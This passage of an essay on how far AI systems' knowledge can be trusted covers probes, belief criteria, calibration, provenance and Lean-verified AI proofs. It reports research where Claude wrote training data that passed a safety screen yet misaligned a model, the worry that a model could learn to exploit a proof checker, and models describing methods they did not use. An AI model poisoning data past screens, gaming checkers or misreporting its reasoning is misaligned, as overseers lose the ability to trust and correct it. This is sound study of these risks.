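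*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus about what models are converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that without a criterion for what a state is about, researchers could mistake a spurious correlation for a shared representation of reality.

Both the convergence results and Kumar and colleagues' findings could be true. Two networks might both represent a horse as more like a donkey than like a bridge, yet do so through very different calculations. The neighbour test compares a layer's outputs, while the skull experiment examines how a network produces them. Convergence would help an inspector see what a model groups together, but it would not by itself explain how the model uses those groups.

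### What the Othello networks hold

Even a state that people can read may not represent anything for the network. Millière and Buckner set out two tests for activations. The state must carry information about something, which researchers check by training a probe to read that information. The network must also use the information, which researchers check by altering the state and seeing whether the output changes to match.

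The network trained to predict Othello moves passes both tests, since researchers could read its internal board and change its moves by altering that board. But researchers who looked more closely found many narrow rules. Kumar and colleagues quote one that applies only when someone has just played on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The network then marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. A person would learn one rule for capturing pieces and apply it anywhere on the board.

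Someone who extracted all these rules would have the same difficulty as a reader of MYCIN's rules, because each rule is clear but their combined effect is not. Nobody chose the network's rules, and some of them conflict, but the network combines them into predictions that are usually right.

Whether the network has a model of the board depends on what counts as a model. It has an internal layout that matches the board and affects its moves. But it doesn't compute this layout by one consistent method, and Millière and Buckner say there is no evidence that it uses the layout to simulate future moves. Yildirim and Paul's "worldly" knowledge seems to require more, since it should let a system work out what would happen if things were different.

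Millière and Buckner also describe a way to test whether a state can be wrong, once a theory has settled what the state represents. Suppose a language model writes "the key are" instead of "the key is". Researchers can check whether the state that normally tracks singular and plural is set to "plural". If it is, and switching it to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented the noun, not because another part of the calculation failed.

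### When a state counts as a belief

A belief needs more than a state for each square of a board. In 2024 the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions for calling a state inside a language model belief-like:

- **Accuracy.** The states that mark statements as true should generally go with true statements. One false belief doesn't break this condition, which concerns the model's record as a whole.
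- **Coherence.** The states should fit together logically. If the model marks "the garden is behind the library" as true, it should mark "the garden is not behind the library" as false.
- **Uniformity.** One method of reading should work across subjects, from gardens to medicine.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state when it produces its answers.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested existing probes that had learned to separate true statements from false ones. When "not" was added to the same statements, the probes did worse than chance. A probe trained on ordinary text might have learned to recognise something that often accompanies truth, such as being a simple positive sentence from Wikipedia, rather than truth itself. This is a reason for some caution about the probes that Slocum and colleagues used, though those researchers also had evidence from the models' behaviour.

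A probe may fail because the model has no single state for truth, or because researchers haven't found that state. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the model has no beliefs, just as failing to read multiplication networks with the wrong transform didn't prove that they were unreadable.

Use and uniformity are much easier to establish for a hand-written system, because the programmer knows where the system keeps its facts and how it looks them up. Accuracy and coherence still need checking, as Cyc's conflicting entries showed.

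### Knowledge a system cannot state

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, proposes a more modest description based on the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge, the kind people have of grammar they cannot explain. Roughly, for a system to have tacit knowledge, its inputs and outputs must make sense as meaningful statements, its processing must respond to structure in its inputs, and cases that follow the same pattern must have a common cause inside the system. Davies called the last condition causal systematicity.

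Suppose a guide can answer ten kinds of question about each of ten places. It might store 100 separate answers, or it might have one state for each place and use that state to answer every kind of question. Both designs give the same answers, but only the second meets the condition. If someone corrected the second guide's state for a garden, its answers about directions, walking times and bus routes to the garden would all change.

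Davies thought that neural networks couldn't meet these conditions. Budding argues that some features of how language models are built do meet them. The examples in this section suggest that networks can differ in whether they meet them. The evolved skull network seems to have a common cause for the skull's two sides, while the trained one mostly does not. Nanda and colleagues' network first memorised separate answers and later replaced them with a shared method, so it could have acquired tacit knowledge of modular addition partway through training. Large models may hold some facts systematically and others piecemeal.

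A system can have tacit knowledge without giving reasons or putting what it knows into words. Inspectors can test for it by changing one internal state and seeing whether all the related answers change too.

### From activations to sentences

In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed "propositional interpretability", which would describe in whole sentences what an AI system believes, wants or suspects. One goal is to keep a running log of these states. While a chatbot answers a visitor, for example, the log might record that the chatbot is 90% confident that the garden is behind the library and that it is trying to keep the answer short. To avoid assuming that machines have minds like ours, Chalmers speaks of generalised attitudes, which play some of the roles of belief and desire but need not share all their features.

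Millière and Buckner present this as a middle path between two extremes. Sceptics think it is a mistake to talk of beliefs in a language model. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, at the other extreme, start from what the models plainly do. If a chatbot answers a question, they argue, we are entitled to credit it with the beliefs and intentions that answering involves, without inspecting its internals. Their argument is less help in finding a belief that the chatbot doesn't express.

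Some recent tools provide a partial version of such a log. The Jacobian lens that Sutradhar and Roger used gives only single words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Its answers are easier to read than a list of numbers, but it can give a plausible answer even when the activations don't contain one.

To test a tool for reading a model's internals, researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. They can train a model to keep a secret or to believe a false fact, as Slocum and colleagues did, then check whether the tool finds it. They should also run the tool on a model without the secret, to see how often it reports one anyway. As a further test, they can change the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes as the tool's reading predicts. A tool that passes these tests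 may still fail on beliefs that researchers did not deliberately train into the model, because the model may store those beliefs differently.

A log of beliefs could be no more reliable than the tool that wrote it. If the tool ignored the word "not", as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes may have done, the log might record that a chatbot believes both that the garden is behind the library and that it isn't.

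## When to believe what a system says it knows

A visitor who asks a chatbot where the public garden is has only the answer to go on, without a probe or log of the chatbot's beliefs. Four things could justify relying on that answer: understanding how the system reached it, knowing how often such answers are right, knowing where the information came from, and being able to check the answer without the system's help. How well each of these supports the answer depends partly on how the system acquired the information.

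### Following the workings

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that bears on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if that person, being human, could never know all of those things. What counts as relevant can vary between people. For example, one mathematician may need to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to mention.

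MYCIN's reasoning about a single patient was short enough for a doctor to follow, but hand-written code can be essentially opaque too. Anyone can read Stockfish's code, but the 2016 version examined about 70 million positions a second. A person checking one position a second without stopping would need over two years to follow one second of its search. Sharing the work among many people, as scientists do with very long proofs, would not help much. Humphreys thinks no group of people could in practice reproduce or understand the computations in most simulations.

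A review of *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives two causes of opacity. A process may be too fast for people to follow, or it may have no explicit algorithm linking its inputs to its outputs. The old Stockfish had only the first problem. If it misjudged a position, a programmer could find the line of code that scored king safety and see what it did. A network that recognises horses also has the second problem, because nobody has stated the rule it uses. In a brain emulation, engineers could look up the state of every simulated neuron and still not know how those neurons stored the garden's location.

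Humphreys later worried that learned systems represent the world in ways people may be unable to interpret. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, restates this as a worry about control. Scientists control a tool to the extent that they can tell whether its results meet their field's standards and can trace how it produced them. A psychiatrist who helps design a system for reading brain scans might choose cortical thickness as an input, and any colleague can question that choice. A network that builds its own features from the pixels may use quantities that mean nothing in psychiatry. Such a network might even classify scans as cancerous because of non-medical information left in the image.

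How much the opacity matters depends on the scientists' goal, so Ratti does not conclude that they have lost control. To explain a cancer, biologists need to know which molecules interact and how, and they can't learn this from a large network's features. To sort tumours into types, they can compare the network's groups with clinical and laboratory measurements. People also decide what the system should aim for. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour. One version of a network flags 95 of the 100 along with 50 healthy people, while another flags 80 along with 5 healthy people. To choose between them, scientists have to decide whether it is worse to miss 15 more tumours or to flag 45 more healthy people.

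This is a good reply to the claim that people have no control at all, but choosing the goal doesn't show that a network reaches it for good reasons. The tumour types are trustworthy because laboratories can check them against other measurements. Ratti's first argument therefore replaces understanding with an independent check as the ground for trust. Ratti also warns that opaque tools can push a science towards the goals they serve well, such as classification, and away from explanation.

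Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read that reasoning even when they can't interpret the weights. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Relying on a record

Most people can't explain how a thermometer works, but they trust it because thermometers are usually right. In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend the same attitude to computer simulations. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts the reliabilist theory of justification. On this view, if someone believes a result because a reliable simulation produced it, the belief is justified, even if nobody can follow the computation.

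Several kinds of evidence can support the reliability of a simulation. Programmers can verify that it solves its equations correctly, validate its results against the world, and test whether small changes in the set-up leave the result roughly the same. They can also look at how earlier simulations succeeded or failed and draw on experts' knowledge. For the program that calculated how far a block slides, programmers could verify the answer by shortening the time steps, which brought it closer to the exact formula. They could validate it by pushing a real block across a real table.

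Durán has since extended the view from simulations to algorithms in general, including medical AI. The view applies to every route, since a record shows how often answers are right, however the system produces them. It also avoids some of the old dispute with internalists, because a visitor who has seen the chatbot's record has a reason to believe its answer even if the chatbot has no reasons for it.

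A record of past answers can also show whether a system's stated confidence can be trusted. Suppose a chatbot has given 100 answers with 90% confidence, and 70 of them were right. A well-calibrated chatbot would usually get between 84 and 96 right, so bad luck is not a plausible explanation. A user should treat this chatbot's "90% sure" as meaning about 70%. That figure is rough, because 70 right answers out of 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 61% to 79%.

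The difference can change what someone should do. Suppose that, as on a test that penalizes wrong answers, a mistake loses three times as much as a right answer gains. Acting on an answer is then worthwhile only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. The visitor should therefore act on the chatbot's answer if that chance is really 90%, but ignore the answer if the chance is only 70%.

Correcting the chatbot's confidence to 70% works only if the new question is like the old ones. This is the generality problem again. If the chatbot got 45 of 50 questions about big cities right but only 25 of 50 about small towns, the best estimate of the chance that it is right about a garden in a small town is 50%.

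A chatbot that claimed 70% confidence in each of 100 answers and got 70 right would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help the visitor find the 30 wrong ones. Rewards for calibrated confidence can make a system's confidence vary more usefully from answer to answer, though in Damani and colleagues' experiment calibration was much worse on unfamiliar tests.

### When the setting changes

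The main objection to relying on a system's record is that it may not carry over to a new setting. Suppose one hospital sends patients with suspected cancer to a scanner that prints a small mark in the corner of each image. Of 1,000 test images, half show cancer, and the mark appears on 475 of those and on 25 of the rest. A network that uses only the mark is right 95% of the time. At a second hospital, where no scanner prints the mark, the network classifies every patient as healthy. If a tenth of the patients there have cancer, it misses every tumour but is still right 90% of the time.

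Each route has its own version of this failure. MYCIN did well on meningitis but gave fatal advice about cholera. A robot with a perfect record in a simulator may push the block too hard on a real table. A chatbot's high approval ratings are a record of pleasing people, which is weak evidence that it knows about gardens. The head gardener's record can count as evidence for an emulation of the gardener only if somebody has shown that the copying preserves memories.

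A track record also belongs to a particular version of a system. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 changed the model's behaviour within days, so conversations from March were a poor guide to how the updated model would behave. When a programmer changes a conventional program, they can list the lines that differ and retest whatever depends on them. Further training may change almost every weight in a model slightly, so a list of the changed weights would do little to narrow down what to retest.

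A computational reliabilist can answer that the reliable process was this network applied to images from this hospital, so a new hospital requires new validation. That is sensible, and regulators could require it. But nobody can validate a system separately for every street and every patient, so somebody has to judge which settings are similar enough. Judging this for the second hospital requires knowing that the network depends on a mark in the corner of the image. A system's record therefore justifies more confidence when people understand at least a little of how the system works, which favours programmed systems when other things are equal.

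### Knowing the source

If the chatbot answers "behind the library, according to the council's map of 3 May", the visitor can consider whether the council would know and whether the map is out of date. To answer this way, the chatbot needs a record of where its information came from, and the routes to knowledge differ more in this respect than in any other.

| How the garden's location got into the system | What record of its origin could exist |
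|---|---|
| A clerk typed it into a table | The clerk's name, the date and the map, stored beside the entry |
| A network learned it from text | The training texts, but usually not which of them produced this answer |
| Reward made the answer more likely | The attempts and their scores, but often not the raters' reasons |
| A program calculated a route to it | The starting values and the rules, which anyone can run again |
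| Engineers copied the gardener's brain | A record of the copying, and perhaps the gardener's memory of finding out |
| A user pasted in a notice | The notice |

A hand-written fact is stored in one place, so its source can be recorded beside it, though a clerk may leave that field blank or copy a mistake from an official map. When a system learns a fact from a sentence, training changes a great many weights slightly, so there is no single place to attach a source. Billions of later adjustments change the same weights again, and the final values don't show which sentence changed them.

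Researchers have two main ways to look for the source afterwards. One is to search the training data for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace*, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds long passages in a model's output that also appear word for word in its training data, which runs to trillions of tokens. This requires access to the data, which the developers of most leading models don't publish. A match doesn't prove that the model got the answer from that text, and the search can miss the real source because a model may state a fact in different words from those it learned it from.

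The other way is to estimate each text's influence on the answer. In the tiny network with one score for "library" and one for "station", the gradients for the two scores were −0.5 and +0.5 when "library" came next. The answer "library" has the same gradients, so multiplying each pair and adding the results gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Multiplying that by the step size of 0.1 gives 0.05, an estimate of how much training on that text reduced the loss for the answer. The true reduction was 0.049. For a text that said "station", the same calculation gives −0.05, meaning that training on it made the answer less likely.

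In a large model, the gradients keep changing during training and there are billions of them for every text, so researchers have to approximate how much each text influenced an answer. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tried this on a model with 8 billion weights. The texts their method picked affected the model's answers more than texts from an ordinary keyword search did, but the keyword search was better at finding texts that stated the fact. Someone who asks for the source of an answer could mean the text that influenced it or the text that states the fact, and these can be different documents.

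Many chatbots avoid the problem by searching for documents and citing them, so the visitor can open the council's page and check the answer. But the answer may not be based on the cited page, since a model can produce "behind the library" from its weights and attach a page that happens to agree.

Even complete records of the training data would not be enough to establish whether the resulting model can be trusted. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues told the company's model Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practise against the screen, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play. The result shows that someone could inspect every text, find nothing wrong and still end up with an untrustworthy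 model, though a deliberate stress test can't show how often ordinary data have such effects. A table entry that passes inspection has no comparable hidden effect on other entries, although hand-written rules can interact.

### Asking the system about itself

The visitor could ask the chatbot whether it really knows and how it found out. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they could answer a question. The predictions were quite good on the kinds of question used in training, but less well calibrated on new kinds. These models evidently held some usable information about the limits of their own knowledge, which a model needs in order to abstain when someone asks for a stranger's birthday.

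Models can also describe some effects of their training. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of risky economic choices, none of which used words such as "risky". When asked about themselves, the models said they tended to take risks. The fine-tuning data did not contain this description, so it came from something training had changed in the models.

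A model's reports about how it reached an answer are less reliable. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features approximated the total, another determined that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked for its method, the model described the standard school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. Different training pressures presumably taught it to add and to explain addition, so its explanation did not have to match the method it used. A calculator can be programmed to print the steps it carries out, so that its report matches its method.

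A model can also be too doubtful. In August 2026 Anthropic described a new result by Claude about the zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. Claude was sceptical of the result and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. The result later passed a computer check. Claude's doubt was reasonable, since most surprising results are wrong, but the check was much better evidence than Claude's doubt or confidence.

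DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, argues that people can treat a language model as a credible expert in limited circumstances, but not as a credible ordinary testifier. One possible reading is that people can trust an expert because of a track record, whereas a testifier vouches for a particular claim and can say how they learned it. The experiments on self-knowledge fit this reading fairly well.

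### Checking a proof without trusting its author

An independent check can make the other three grounds unnecessary. Mathematical proof is the clearest case. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that about a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones, *A* and "*A* implies this statement". If earlier lines show that a number is divisible by 12, and that any number divisible by 12 is divisible by 4, the next line may state that the number is divisible by 4.

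This definition doesn't refer to the author, so how a proof was found has no bearing on whether it is correct. The test for each line is whether it follows from the earlier ones, and that test is the same if a mathematician worked the line out, a network guessed it after a thousand failures, or someone dreamed it. An author who is wrong 99% of the time can still produce a correct proof, as long as something rejects the other attempts.

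Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how tightly spheres can be packed, took about 20 years of human labour, whereas in 2026 an AI system produced 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

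On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and says that a key idea near the end came from Claude. The release consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain the argument.

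Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about such code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. The first is whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which no natural numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it could pass Lean's check, but a proof of a misstated theorem that happened to be true could pass and mislead everyone who relied on it.

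The mismatch can also be more obvious. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and Buzzard counts around 38 in which the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think that the proof of the conjecture had been checked.

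Buzzard's other questions are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the intended statement and whether the proof is valid. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four the day after the release. The statement was already in Mathlib, where specialists had checked it, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement.

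Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Using several guards against a fault in any one of them, and Lean itself has had a bug that affected its soundness. The checkers worked on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them. This precaution addresses the one remaining worry about the route, which is that a model rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof might learn to exploit the checker.

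*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled successfully and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, an agent that uses the same family of models that helped to find the proof. The verdict came from the checkers, which anyone can rerun without Claude. If Claude had given the verdict, its connection to the proof would be a serious weakness.

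### Correct but not yet understood

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he does not know a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees that this is impossible, and the failed attempt convinces them in a way no certificate could.

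A reliabilist would say that Friedman is too strict, because a belief that rests on several independent checkers is about as reliable as beliefs get. His standard would also rule out much of what mathematicians have long accepted from one another. Still, he has identified something a certificate leaves out. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out two days after the release that everyone now accepted the proof but nobody had yet understood it.

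Two months before, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed a declaration about this gap, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major open problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, people could not solve a famous problem without new ideas, so a solution was a sure sign of them. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified those ideas for years, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will leave no time for this.

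Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret what AI systems produce in the same way. He may be right, but somebody still has to interpret a proof after it has been checked. The two sides disagree about how mathematics should be organised, but neither disputes that a proof can be correct without being understood.

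The difference also affects what a person can do with the result. Someone who trusts the certificate can use the Riemann hypothesis in the next proof. But to find out whether the same idea would settle a related problem, they have to understand the argument, or ask a system that can use it and check its answer too.

### Questions that no checker settles

Lean can't prove that the garden is behind the library, because its proofs start from axioms and the location of a garden doesn't follow from any. But the visitor can walk there and look, and a programmer can run tests on an agent's code. These checks are weaker than a proof, because the tests may be wrong and the garden may be moved, but they also work the same way however the system reached its answer.

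Other questions have answers that nobody can check by looking. Suppose the council asks a chatbot whether it should move the garden to the station. The answer depends on who uses the garden now, who would use it later and how much quiet matters compared with convenience. If the council follows the advice, it will never see what would have happened otherwise.

One substitute is to ask several systems. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising mathematical argument, then reading it critically himself. He finds their objections useful but does not treat their agreement as settling the matter, because their errors are not independent. Suppose each of three models misses a certain kind of mistake 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it in 0.8% of cases. If they learned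 from much the same texts and share the same blind spot, all three could miss it in nearly 20%. Agreement among three such models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent checks.

How each source came to know things is one of the few clues to whether two sources are independent. A hand-written route planner and a language model are less likely to share a mistake than two language models are, and a resident who walks through the garden every day may share none of their mistakes. The council can also separate the parts of the question that someone can check, such as the cost of the move and the number of people who pass the station, from the part about quiet and convenience. A chatbot's record on factual questions is little help with that part, so the council will have to judge the chatbot's reasons as it would judge anyone's.
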